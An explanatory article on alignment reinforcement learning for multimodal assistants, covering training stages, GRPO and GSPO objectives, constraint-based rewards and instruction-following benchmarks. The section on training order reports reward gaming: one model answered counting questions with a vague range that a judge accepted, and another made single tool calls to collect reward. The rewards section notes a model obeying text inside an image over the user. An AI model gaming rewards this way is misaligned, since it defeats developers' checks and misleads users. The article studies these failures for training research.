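# Alignment reinforcement learning after reasoning training in multimodal assistants

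## Background: how a model is trained to reason and why another stage follows

A multimodal assistant is a chat program built on a model that takes in text and images (often video too) and replies in text. Alignment reinforcement learning (alignment RL), which some developers call general RL, is a stage that some run near the end of training such a model. By then the model can usually work through a mathematics problem or read a chart. Alignment RL trains other aspects of its replies, such as keeping to the length users ask for, using the layout that the surrounding software needs, and answering open questions in ways people like.

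Reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's comparisons between responses, came before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, January 2025) describes a text-only model that went through a general stage, aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness, after its reasoning stage.

### From language model to assistant

Keye-VL-1.5, an 8-billion-parameter model from the short-video company Kuaishou, is a convenient example because the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes its whole training sequence. The model has three parts. A vision encoder cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model, Qwen3-8B, then generates the text.

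The projector starts with random weights, so the Keye team first trained it alone, with the other two parts frozen. They then trained all three parts on captions, text inside images, object locations and questions about pictures. This phase, called pre-training, ended with cleaner data and much longer inputs. The corpus contained more than a trillion tokens (a token is a word, part of a word, or the equivalent piece of an image).

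A pre-trained model can continue a text about a picture, but it makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. The Keye team drew on a pool of over 7.5 million examples, then added a round of training on pairs of better and worse responses. That extra round was unusual until recently. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* that most multimodal models stopped at supervised fine-tuning.

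The model is next trained on long worked solutions, a step developers call a cold start. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces occasionally, so it helps to show the model some complete chains of reasoning first. The Keye team sampled such chains from existing models, had a model grade both the final answer and each step, and had people correct the solutions that reached the right answer by doubtful reasoning. A cold start is not required. DeepSeek-AI skipped it, along with all supervised fine-tuning, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental text-only model that still learned to reason but wrote responses that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

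Reasoning RL then trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, code, logic puzzles, chart questions and counting the objects in a picture. The gains can be very large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this kind of training.

Developers divide training into stages differently. The multimodal model in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) goes through one reinforcement learning phase whose objectives include reasoning, agentic behaviour and human preferences. Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists distillation from several teacher models as part of post-training.

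### One step of group-based training

In one training step, for example, the model receives a photo of a café receipt for a €41.40 lunch for three, along with the question of what each person owes if they split the bill evenly. The correct answer is €13.80.

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. Each is a rollout. Say there are four.
2. A program compares each final answer with 13.80. One rollout has it right and scores 1. Three misread a digit or divide wrongly, and score 0.
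3. The training code subtracts the group's mean score, 0.25, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43. The correct rollout ends up at +1.73 and each wrong one at −0.58. These numbers are the advantages.
4. The training code adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the correct rollout more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantages.

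Groups are larger in practice, and DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses per question for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced this scheme as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needed a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate a response's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score as that estimate, so it doesn't need the second model.

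If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. Before each new round of reasoning RL, the Keye team therefore kept only problems the model solved some of the time. For problems it always failed, they added hints to the prompt, starting with a bare concept and going as far as a full solution, until the model produced a correct response.

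### GRPO, GSPO and the unit of correction

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers sample a large batch and make several weight updates from it. For DeepSeek-R1, developers split each batch of 8,192 rollouts into 16 portions and made one update from each. After the first update, the model in training differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts. GRPO and its successor both handle this mismatch with a ratio between new and old probabilities, but they differ in which probabilities they compare.

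In GRPO there is one ratio for every token. It is the probability that the current model gives the token, divided by the probability that the older model gave it when it wrote the rollout. Both probabilities take into account the prompt and everything the rollout contains before that token.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaced it with one ratio for the whole rollout. Their method, GSPO, adjusts the weights to maximise

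$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i(\theta)\,\hat{A}_i,\;c_i(\theta)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right],\qquad c_i(\theta)=\text{clip}\big(s_i(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\big)$$

where the advantage and the ratio are

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r(x,y_i)-\text{mean}\big(\{r(x,y_j)\}_{j=1}^{G}\big)}{\text{std}\big(\{r(x,y_j)\}_{j=1}^{G}\big)},\qquad s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

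The symbols are these:

- $x$ is a prompt (for a multimodal model, text and image together) and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts.
- $G$ is the number of rollouts per prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th of them, and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's current weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the weights that produced the rollouts. $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model would write $y_i$ in reply to $x$.
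- $r(x,y_i)$ is the reward, between 0 and 1, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage from step 3 above.
- $s_i(\theta)$ is the sequence-level ratio. Because of the exponent $1/|y_i|$, it equals the geometric mean of the rollout's token ratios.
- $c_i(\theta)$ is the same ratio after clipping: $\text{clip}$ replaces any value outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range, and $\varepsilon$ sets the width.
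- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$ and over the groups of rollouts that the model with the old weights wrote for them.

The $\min$ and the clip together act as a brake. For a rollout with a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective only until $s_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and after that the rollout has no further pull on the weights. For a negative advantage the same happens at $1-\varepsilon$ on the way down. (The full GRPO objective also has a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which Zheng and colleagues leave out of their formulas for brevity.)

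Suppose a correct rollout has 2,000 tokens, and an update has doubled the probability of one of them and left the rest unchanged. GRPO gives that token a ratio of 2. This exceeds the upper limit of 1.27 that Zheng and colleagues set for GRPO in their comparison, so the token drops out of the update and the other 1,999 stay in. GSPO gives the whole rollout a ratio of $2^{1/2000}$, about 1.00035, which is just under their GSPO limit of 1.0004. If the probability of a second token also doubled, the ratio would exceed that limit and the entire rollout would drop out.

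Zheng and colleagues made the change because the reward is given for the whole response, so they think the correction should apply to the whole response too. Reweighting by probability ratios works when averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample at each token position. They argue that its ratios therefore mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses until training collapses. In their experiments on a text-only model, GSPO scored higher than GRPO for the same computation, even though it discarded a share of tokens about a hundred times as large.

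It seems fairly clear that GSPO trained well in this comparison, but less clear why. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment on a text-only model of the same design. The experiment compared GSPO with and without the sequence-level ratio as a weight, keeping the sequence-level clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the clipping, rather than the weighting, accounts for GSPO's performance. GSPO also applies a single factor to the whole reasoning trace, so it cannot treat one segment differently from another, a limitation that *HISPO* (2026) aims to remove.

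Another argument for GSPO concerns mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks. Zheng and colleagues found that one update could change about 10% of the sub-networks active for the same rollout, which makes token ratios fluctuate. Keye-VL-1.5 has no such routing, so this argument does not apply to it. Its developers still used GSPO for both reasoning RL and alignment RL, changing the prompts and rewards between the two stages.

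### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

In reasoning RL, the core reward depends only on the final answer. In the receipt example, one rollout gives €13.80 in a single line. Another reaches the same answer after nine hundred words that switch between two languages and include a lecture on the diners' spending. Both score 1 and get the same advantage, so training does not favour either.

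The prompt might also require an answer of at most ten words. If all four rollouts give the correct €13.80 but three of them are a page long, a program that checks only the amount scores all four 1. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing about the limit. If the program also counts words, and awards 1 only when the amount is right and the reply is short enough, the rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the short one gets an advantage of +1.73.

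Length and style can still shift as by-products of reasoning RL. If rollouts with longer reasoning are correct more often, training makes long reasoning more common even without a reward for length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek-AI attributed the model's limited ability in writing and open-domain questions to its training's narrow focus on reasoning tasks.

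Templates are a partial exception, because developers can check them easily and often do so early. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to correctness and to placing the reasoning between the required markers. For DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, the developers added a reward for the proportion of the reasoning written in the target language. This lowered performance slightly, but they kept it because it made the reasoning more readable.

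None of this shows that reasoning RL makes a model worse at following instructions. If the reward doesn't depend on word limits, the model might still keep to them as well as it did before, so the effect has to be tested by experiment.

### The three targets of alignment RL

The Keye team lists three dimensions that alignment RL should improve, and the same receipt can illustrate all of them.

Instruction following means doing what the user explicitly asks, in content, length, structure and style. For example, a user might upload a receipt and ask for only the food items, as valid JSON with no more than five entries. A program can check that the JSON is valid and count the entries. If the user also asked for a cheerful tone, a person or a model would have to judge it.

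Format adherence means following a template that the developer has set and the user may not know about. Keye-VL-1.5 has several, including a thinking mode, which puts a marked block of reasoning before the answer, and a non-thinking mode, which has no reasoning. In thinking mode, the model should divide €41.40 by three inside the block and give the answer, €13.80, after it. A response that never closes the block breaks the template even if the arithmetic is right, and an app that hides the reasoning might then show the user nothing.

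Preference alignment covers questions with no single correct reply. For example, a user might share a photo of a receipt and ask whether the lunch was expensive. People will probably prefer a response that uses the prices on the receipt, includes the caveat that the answer depends on the city, and avoids scolding. No rule captures these preferences, so developers typically use a reward model trained on comparisons between responses.

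The targets differ in where the requirement comes from, which can be the user's words, the developer's template, or people's general preferences. One response can satisfy some targets and fail others, and sometimes the targets conflict. If the user writes "just the number, nothing else" while the assistant is in thinking mode, the template still requires a block of reasoning before the number. The developer has to decide, when writing the reward, whether that block violates the user's instruction.

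## What developers report about the stage and its place in training

Most of what outsiders know about alignment RL comes from the technical reports that developers publish with their models. Developers agree fairly closely in these reports on what the stage should teach. They disagree much more about where it belongs in training, and some don't run it as a separate stage.

### Keye-VL-1.5 from start to finish

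In Kuaishou's Keye-VL-1.5, alignment RL came last, after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization (training on pairs of responses), a cold start and several rounds of reasoning RL. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (September 2025) calls the reasoning rounds "General RL", but the Qwen team at Alibaba uses that name for the alignment stage.

To build the pairs, the team sampled responses to 250,000 open-source examples, 150,000 text-only examples and 26,000 human-annotated examples. It used a reward model and the human annotations to sort the responses into better and worse.

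After the cold start, the team tested the model and found it weak at plain text, mathematics and reading text in images, including licence plates, street signs and official seals. The team trained specialist copies of the model to fix such weaknesses, then merged their weights with the original's.

Reasoning RL then ran as a loop:

1. Train the cold-start model with reasoning RL.
2. Have the resulting model answer the cold-start prompts again. Wherever the reward model scores a new response above the existing example, swap the new one in.
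3. Train a new cold-start model on the updated examples.
4. Use that model to choose the problems for the next round.

In the second step, the reward model scores solutions on redundancy and relevance as well as correctness. These scores determine which solutions the next cold-start model imitates, so preferences were probably shaping Keye-VL-1.5's style well before alignment RL began.

Alignment RL also used GSPO, with three sets of prompts. The largest set contains 40,000 instruction queries, 17,000 multimodal and 23,000 text-only. Each query has two to six types of constraint, drawn from a list of 25 hard and 20 soft types.

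The next set has 12,000 mathematics and logic queries, each with three to five prescribed steps. A query about the café receipt might tell the model to read the total, count the diners, divide, and round to the nearest cent. A program checks the answer, €13.80, and a judge model checks whether the reasoning followed the steps. A response that reaches the right answer by different steps loses part of its reward.

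The remaining prompts are questions about recent news, which the model can answer only by searching the internet. The team rewarded useful searches, correct summaries of the search results, and final answers consistent with both. The team doesn't state how many of these questions it used.

More than half of the instruction queries have no image, which is a little surprising for a multimodal assistant. The team doesn't explain why, but it may have expected instruction following learned from text to carry over to queries with images, since a word limit works the same way in both.

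It is even less clear which prompts the team used for preference alignment. The team names it as one of the stage's three targets and describes a reward model for tasks with no reference answer, but none of the three prompt sets consists of such tasks. The team may have left a further set out of its description, or the reward model may also have scored some of the prompts above.

### Where the three targets come from

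The list of targets closely matches one from Qwen3, Alibaba's text-only model family of May 2025. The largest Qwen3 models went through a cold start, reasoning RL on 3,995 problems, supervised fine-tuning that added a non-thinking mode, and then general RL. The general RL stage covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, grouped under five abilities, including instruction following, format following and preference alignment.

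The Qwen and Keye teams defined instruction following in almost the same terms. For open-ended questions, the Qwen team wanted helpfulness, engagement and style, and the Keye team wanted reliability, interactivity and style. Both teams combined rewards from fixed rules, a prompted model that compares a response with a reference answer, and a trained reward model for questions that have no reference.

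Qwen3's other two abilities were using tools over several turns and handling specialised tasks, such as answering from retrieved documents. The Keye team kept a version of the retrieval task in its news questions, and its pipeline overview lists retrieval alongside the three targets.

Keye-VL-1.5 uses Qwen3-8B as its language model, so some borrowing is to be expected. This also makes the effect of Keye's alignment RL harder to isolate. The Qwen team used distillation to train its 8-billion-parameter model instead of putting it through all four stages, which cut the computing time to about a tenth. In distillation, a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs and word probabilities of a larger one. Qwen3-8B could therefore have acquired the effects of the larger models' alignment training indirectly.

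The Keye team gives its starting point as "Qwen3-8B", which suggests the post-trained model rather than Qwen3-8B-Base, the pre-trained version that Alibaba also released. If so, Keye's alignment RL was partly strengthening behaviour that the language model had already learned, or repairing it after multimodal pre-training.

### Qwen3-VL and the correction of rare faults

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (November 2025) describes the Qwen team's multimodal model. The team fine-tuned it on about 1.2 million supervised examples, a third of them text-only, then applied distillation, reasoning RL on roughly 30,000 problems, and general RL, in that order. The distillation used only text, but the team reports that it improved reasoning about images as well.

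Qwen3-VL's general RL covers many of the same tasks as supervised fine-tuning: answering questions about pictures, captioning, reading text, converting documents, locating objects and reading clocks. Its two main targets are instruction following and preference alignment. Programs still check format adherence, but it is no longer listed as a separate target. A likely reason is that Alibaba released the thinking and non-thinking versions as separate models, so no single model has to switch between the two templates.

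The Qwen team also used the stage to correct mistaken assumptions from supervised fine-tuning, a purpose missing from the Qwen3 list. For example, a model that has seen thousands of ordinary dogs may answer "four" when asked how many legs a dog has in a photo edited to show five, without counting them. A reward for style or helpfulness would not reliably catch this error, because a wrong answer can still be well written and sound helpful. The team therefore added tasks that provoke such errors and have known answers, including counting objects in counter-intuitive scenes and telling the time from difficult clock faces.

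The rewards for these tasks would work just as well in reasoning RL, but the Qwen team put the tasks in the later stage because of the fault the tasks correct. The division between the two stages therefore doesn't depend simply on whether answers can be checked.

Rare faults need a different approach. The Qwen team wanted to suppress inappropriate language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting errors, but found ordinary general RL an inefficient way to do it because these faults seldom occur. Some illustrative arithmetic shows why. Suppose the model falls into a loop of repeated text once in every 1,000 responses, and training samples 16 rollouts per prompt. The chance that a group contains at least one looping rollout is

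$$1-0.999^{16}\approx 1.6\%$$

In the other 98.4% of groups, a penalty for looping changes nothing, because no rollout incurs it. Now suppose the developers collect prompts on which the model loops a quarter of the time. The chance becomes

$$1-0.75^{16}\approx 99\%$$

and almost every group has both looping and clean rollouts to compare. This is in essence what the Qwen team did. It assembled a dedicated set of prompts known to bring out the faults and applied penalties there at high frequency.

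During reasoning RL, the team had already penalised responses in a different language from the prompt. The team still lists language mixing among the faults that general RL had to address, so the earlier penalty evidently did not remove it completely. The team's description of general RL does not give the number of prompts, either overall or in the fault-provoking set.

### Other ways to order the training

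Training for STEP3-VL-10B, a multimodal model from the Chinese company StepFun, begins with a sequence similar to Keye's. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), reasoning RL ran for 600 iterations, followed by 300 of preference training. StepFun says this order builds a foundation on verifiable tasks before turning to subjective preferences.

For the preference training, the developers selected prompts with no checkable answer and compared each rollout with a response from a more capable model. They also penalized mismatched languages and unjustified confidence, and gave zero reward to any response with fabricated references.

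StepFun reports using 512 prompts per iteration for both the reasoning and preference parts of training, with 16 rollouts per prompt for reasoning and 8 for preferences. Across all iterations, that comes to about 4.9 million rollouts for reasoning and 1.2 million for preferences, a ratio of four to one.

The developers then describe 500 more iterations, again with verifiable rewards, in which the model reads 16 to 24 earlier attempts at a problem and writes a combined answer. If the steps ran in the order given, preference training came in the middle, and STEP3-VL-10B finished its training on checkable problems.

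NVIDIA arranged things differently for a model that takes in text, images, video and audio. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), published in April, lists five steps after supervised fine-tuning:

1. Preference optimization.
2. Text RL.
3. Image RL, on about 74,000 prompts.
4. Omni-modal RL, on about 120,000 prompts that span images, video, audio and text.
5. Text RL again.

The name of the first step is slightly misleading, because the step had more to do with accuracy than with people's tastes. NVIDIA sampled responses to visual tasks and labelled them good or bad according to whether the outcome was correct. It introduces human feedback in text RL, where it combines that feedback with verifiable rewards and reuses data from its earlier text models. The image and omni-modal steps mainly reward checkable answers, though they also include some unanswerable prompts that train the model to abstain.

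The part of this sequence that most resembles alignment RL is therefore text-only, and it comes both before and after the main multimodal steps. NVIDIA doesn't explain why it returned to text at the end, but it says it staged the training to protect the language model's existing abilities. In both text steps, it also froze the weights that turn input tokens into numbers, to limit drift between stages. The final text step might serve the same purpose by restoring abilities that the image and audio training had weakened.

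Other developers, like those of HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, train for the objectives together. Zhipu AI trained its multimodal models GLM-4.1V-Thinking and GLM-4.5V (2025) on science problems, text reading, video understanding, control of computer interfaces and instruction following in one mixed phase, using both verifiable rewards and a reward model. It ran pilot experiments in each domain to decide that domain's share of the mixture.

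Mixing tasks keeps the model practising every ability, but a flawed reward for one task can harm performance on others. In one experiment by the GLM developers, the scoring for questions about several images was easy to exploit. After about 150 training steps, progress on science and mathematics stalled and benchmark scores in those subjects fell sharply, even though the scoring for those subjects was sound. In another pilot, the model learned to answer counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the judge model accepted this answer.

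Distillation complicates all of these sequences, because a model can acquire the results of alignment RL from a teacher model without going through the stage itself. The Qwen team relied on distillation for its smaller models, and Kuaishou has since adopted it for Keye-VL-2.0.

### What the descriptions leave out

The table compares the sequences after the first round of supervised fine-tuning (for Qwen3, after the cold start). All models except Qwen3 are multimodal.

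| Model | Later training, in order | Figures given for the alignment part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (May 2025, text-only) | Reasoning RL; fine-tuning for a non-thinking mode; general RL | More than 20 tasks |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking and GLM-4.5V (2025) | One mixed RL phase | No separate stage |
| Keye-VL-1.5 (September 2025) | Preference optimization; cold start and reasoning RL, repeated; alignment RL | 40,000 instruction queries, 12,000 reasoning queries, unstated number of news questions |
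| Qwen3-VL (November 2025) | Distillation; reasoning RL; general RL | No number of prompts |
| STEP3-VL-10B (January 2026) | Reasoning RL; preference RL; RL on combining parallel attempts | 300 iterations of 512 prompts |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (April 2026) | Preference optimization; text RL; image RL; omni-modal RL; text RL | No separate stage |

The most important detail missing from the developers' reports is probably how they weighted the rewards. Keye's alignment RL has three kinds of reward, and its developers don't explain how they combined them. Without the weights, nobody outside Kuaishou can tell whether the training favoured a stiff response that keeps to the user's word limit or a charming one that runs twenty words over. NVIDIA says its image RL uses a linear combination of an outcome score and a format score, but doesn't give the coefficients.

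Developers often omit the length of training too. StepFun gives the number of iterations, but the Keye team says only that it used 40,000 queries for alignment RL, not how many passes it made over them.

Even detailed figures don't always add up. NVIDIA gives a total of 120,000 prompts for omni-modal RL, but the sources it itemises come to about 66,000. Text-only reasoning prompts, for which it gives no count, may account for much of the difference. NVIDIA also puts the image portion at about 32,000, but four of the image components alone total more than 38,000.

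Public code does little to fill these gaps. NVIDIA's *Stage 1*, a public guide to reproducing the reinforcement learning, includes only the 3 of 25 training environments that have public data. Its sequence ends after image RL, without the omni-modal step or the second text step. The guide is also inconsistent about image RL. One passage describes a working launch script, but another says the script stops with an error because NVIDIA hasn't implemented it yet.

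Accounts of failure are scarce, and those from the GLM developers are valuable because a report that describes only the final recipe doesn't show how many fixes came before it. The Qwen team gives another account, from a separate part of Qwen3-VL's training that taught the model to use image tools. In early experiments, the model learned to make a single tool call whatever the task, because that was enough to earn the reward. The team then added a reward based on how many calls the task should need.

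These descriptions are still good evidence of what the developers chose to spend computing time on and roughly how much data they used. They are also fairly convincing evidence of which problems the developers ran into, since nobody would assemble prompts that make a model repeat itself if the model never did so.

These reports are much weaker evidence that the stage works, or that one order is better than another. The models in the table differ in size, data and algorithm, so comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of the order. The agreement on targets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five multimodal efforts in the table (Keye-VL-1.5, Qwen3-VL and STEP3-VL-10B) use language models from the Qwen3 family. Attributing a change in behaviour to alignment RL requires at least comparing the same model just before and just after the stage.

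## Rewards for following the user's instructions

Of the three targets, instruction following is the easiest to turn into a reward, because a short program can check many of the things users ask for. It is still hard to score requirements that need judgement, and a program that counts words can't check whether the response answers the question.

### Attaching constraints to a question

Developers mostly manufacture the training prompts. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used a simple recipe for text-only models:

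1. Take an ordinary request from a public set of fine-tuning examples.
2. Choose between one and six constraint templates and fill in their variables. A template that caps the number of sentences, for instance, needs a number.
3. Append the constraints to the request, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictions such as all capitals and all lower case.

Each template comes with a Python function that tests whether a response complies. Nobody has to write a reference answer, so prompts are easy to produce, and most of the experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 of them. The question and the constraints can be an odd match. In one prompt, the question is how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the answer must be at least 972 words long and include the word "interview" at least five times.

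Prompts with images need more preparation. In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) built 13,547 multimodal training prompts in Chinese and English, with an average of three constraints each. For most of these prompts, they filtered out sparse or repetitive images, had one model choose a task to suit each image, and had another work the constraints into a natural-sounding request. They then had a model answer each prompt and kept only the prompts whose answers passed every check. This filter removes prompts with contradictory constraints, and probably also some whose constraints could be met but were too hard for the answering model.

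To check a word limit, the team's programs count words in English and characters in Chinese, because Chinese has no spaces between words.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and prescribed steps

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* divides the constraints in the model's instruction queries into hard ones, such as keywords, punctuation, pronunciation and output format, and soft ones, such as text style and semantics. Programs score the hard constraints, and a multimodal model prompted to act as judge scores the soft ones.

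Suppose a user uploads the café receipt and asks for a description in at most 40 words, in the voice of a disappointed food critic. A program can count the words and will give the same result every time. Checking whether the critic sounds disappointed requires a judge, whose score may depend on how its prompt defines disappointment.

Programs can check some constraints that depend on the image if the developers know the right answer. Xiao and colleagues included prompts that ask for an object's location in a particular notation. One program checks the notation, and another checks how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. Other prompts ask the model to transcribe an image that contains a written task. In one example, the text in the image asks the reader to classify a restaurant review. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct replied "Negative", following the instruction in the image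 instead of the user's. A program accepts a response only if it differs from the written text by less than about 10% of its characters.

Keye's prescribed-step tasks, where a program scores the answer and a judge scores the route, extend the idea of a constraint to the reasoning itself. A user may need a particular method, as a pupil does when the teacher wants to see long division. Suppose that each score counts for half and that four rollouts on the receipt come out like this:

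- The right answer by the prescribed steps scores 1.
- The right answer by a shortcut scores 0.5.
- The prescribed steps with a slip in the division score 0.5.
- A wrong answer by other steps scores 0.

With equal weights, a response that takes the shortcut and gives €13.80 earns no more than one that follows the requested method and gives €13.08. A developer who cares more about getting the bill right than about the method would have to give the answer a larger weight.

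### Adding up the constraints

Most queries have several constraints, so the developer also has to decide how to combine the results into one reward. Suppose the user asks what the three diners ate and wants the answer in at most 30 words, as bullet points, with the total included and no commas. Four rollouts meet 4, 3, 3 and 2 of these constraints. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every constraint is met and 0 otherwise. A fractional reward is the share of constraints met.

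| Rollout | Met | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Fractional reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complies fully | 4 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| B: too long | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C: contains a comma | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | 0 |
| D: too long, no bullet points | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.50 | −1.41 |

The all-or-nothing reward teaches the model to write more responses like A and fewer like B, C and D, without distinguishing near misses from poor attempts. The fractional reward also makes A more probable, but it makes only D less probable and has no direct effect on B or C.

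The difference matters more when no rollout meets every constraint. If A had also missed one constraint, the all-or-nothing rewards would all be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. The fractional rewards would still give D an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58 each.

This happens more often as constraints accumulate, and a Keye query can have up to six types. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of meeting them all is

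$$0.9^2=81\%\ \text{for two constraints},\qquad 0.9^6\approx 53\%\ \text{for six.}$$

The expected fractional reward is 0.9 in both cases. A model that meets each of six constraints half the time has about a 1.6% chance of meeting them all. Even with 16 rollouts per prompt, roughly 78% of groups would contain no fully compliant response, so they would provide no training signal under an all-or-nothing reward.

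With fractional rewards, a model that always ignores the hardest of four constraints but meets the other three still gets a reward of 0.75, even if the user cared most about the ignored one. Neither scheme shows the model which constraint it missed, since B and C get identical advantages for different mistakes.

Recent experiments mostly give partial credit. Xiao and colleagues use the fraction of constraints met, and Pyatkin and colleagues add up the constraint scores, with an adjustable weight for each. With equal weights, the two methods are equivalent in GRPO because every rollout in a group has the same constraints and the training code rescales the scores. The Keye team doesn't specify how it combines the scores within a query.

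### From Tülu 3 to current practice

Tülu 3, a family of text-only models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, was an early case of reinforcement learning on checkable instructions. The gain on IFEval, a test of checkable constraints, was small. Pyatkin and colleagues measured the 8-billion-parameter model at 81.1 before its reinforcement learning stage and 82.4 after.

They then trained the earlier of these two checkpoints on a wider variety of constraints, with several per prompt, and it reached 92.2. They also compared reinforcement learning with preference optimization, using the same prompts and starting model. Reinforcement learning reached 89.7 on IFEval, and preference optimization reached 79.7. This may be partly because preference pairs need at least one good response, and the five models that supplied the responses met all the constraints on only 6% to 26% of prompts,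 mostly the same easy ones. In reinforcement learning, a program can reward any response that meets the constraints during training.

Later work has mainly widened what the reward covers. *VerIF* (2025) combines programs with a judge, as Keye does. *STAIF* (2026) uses preference alignment for soft constraints and verifiable rewards for hard ones. The Allen Institute trained its text-only OLMo 3 models on checkable instructions alongside other tasks, and Xiao and colleagues have applied programmatic rewards to multimodal models.

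### What the benchmarks measure

IFEval (2023) contains text-only prompts with 25 templates for constraints such as length, keywords, letter case and format, and programs score the responses. By 2025 it no longer separated good models from mediocre ones, and some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on those 25 templates, so they built IFBench. The benchmark, which is also scored by programs, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as writing two statements for every question. The requests come from real chatbot conversations, and people checked that each request was compatible with its constraint.

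Neither benchmark requires an image, so a multimodal model's scores on them don't measure whether it can follow an instruction that refers to a picture.

*MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) pairs 400 images with handwritten prompts that nobody should be able to answer correctly without seeing the image. One prompt asks for two objects that the dog in the photo can see without moving its head, as bullet points and within 20 words. GPT-4o judges the response, awarding up to four points for taking the dog's viewpoint and up to two for each of the other requirements. When a prompt asks for a description of the image, that part always carries the most points.

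MM-IFEval has one set of items with constraints on the text of the response and another with constraints that depend on perceiving the image. He, Ju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* that it still mostly tests text. They show examples of responses that contradict the image but still pass because the judge checks for compliance with the instruction's wording.

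In He and colleagues' own benchmark, VC-IFEval, a judge compares each response with one that the same model wrote without the image. Half of the score depends on whether seeing the image helped. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model, with preference optimization on image-dependent constraints. Its VC-IFEval score rose from 57.3 to 66.1, but its MM-IFEval score rose only from 54.3 to 55.8. The training data came from the same pipeline as VC-IFEval, which probably explains some of the difference in gains. The rest fits their argument that the two benchmarks measure different abilities.

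The choice between all-or-nothing and fractional scoring also affects benchmark results. On IFEval, the untrained version of that model met 74.2% of individual constraints but met every constraint on only 64.5% of prompts, so the scoring method alone changes its score by almost ten points.

### Transfer to constraints the model has not practised

A model trained only on the types of constraint in a test may not learn to follow other types. IFBench can detect this because none of its constraint types appear in the training data of Pyatkin and colleagues. Their training raised the Tülu 3 checkpoint's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 (the paper's introduction gives 45.9). This suggests that a substantial part of the skill transfers to new constraints, at least in text-only models.

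The transfer is uneven. Accuracy rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on constraints about individual words and from 13.3 to 36.7 on constraints about sentences, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting constraints. When the team left whole categories out of training, IFEval scores fell most without length and keyword constraints. Leaving out letter case or format made little difference, so the model apparently learned those constraints from the other categories or could already follow them.

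Variety helped in other ways:

- Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with three or fewer, even though IFBench prompts contain at most two.
- Training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences prepared the model less well for limits of 1 to 20 than training on a range that covered both.
- Rewriting an earlier answer to meet a new constraint was a somewhat separate skill. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on single-turn IFBench after training on single-turn prompts, 34.7 after training on rewriting, and 54.8 after training on a mixture.

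The advantage of reinforcement learning over preference optimization also shrank on unfamiliar constraints. In the controlled comparison, which used about 32,000 prompts, reinforcement learning scored ten points higher on IFEval but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3). The run that reached 44.6 started from the same checkpoint, so the choice of data may matter more here than the choice of algorithm.

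*VerIF* reports a similar result using a reward that combines a program and a judge. Its training data covered only length, keyword, format, content and style constraints, but performance improved on most of IFEval's constraint types. The larger gains were among the types covered in training.

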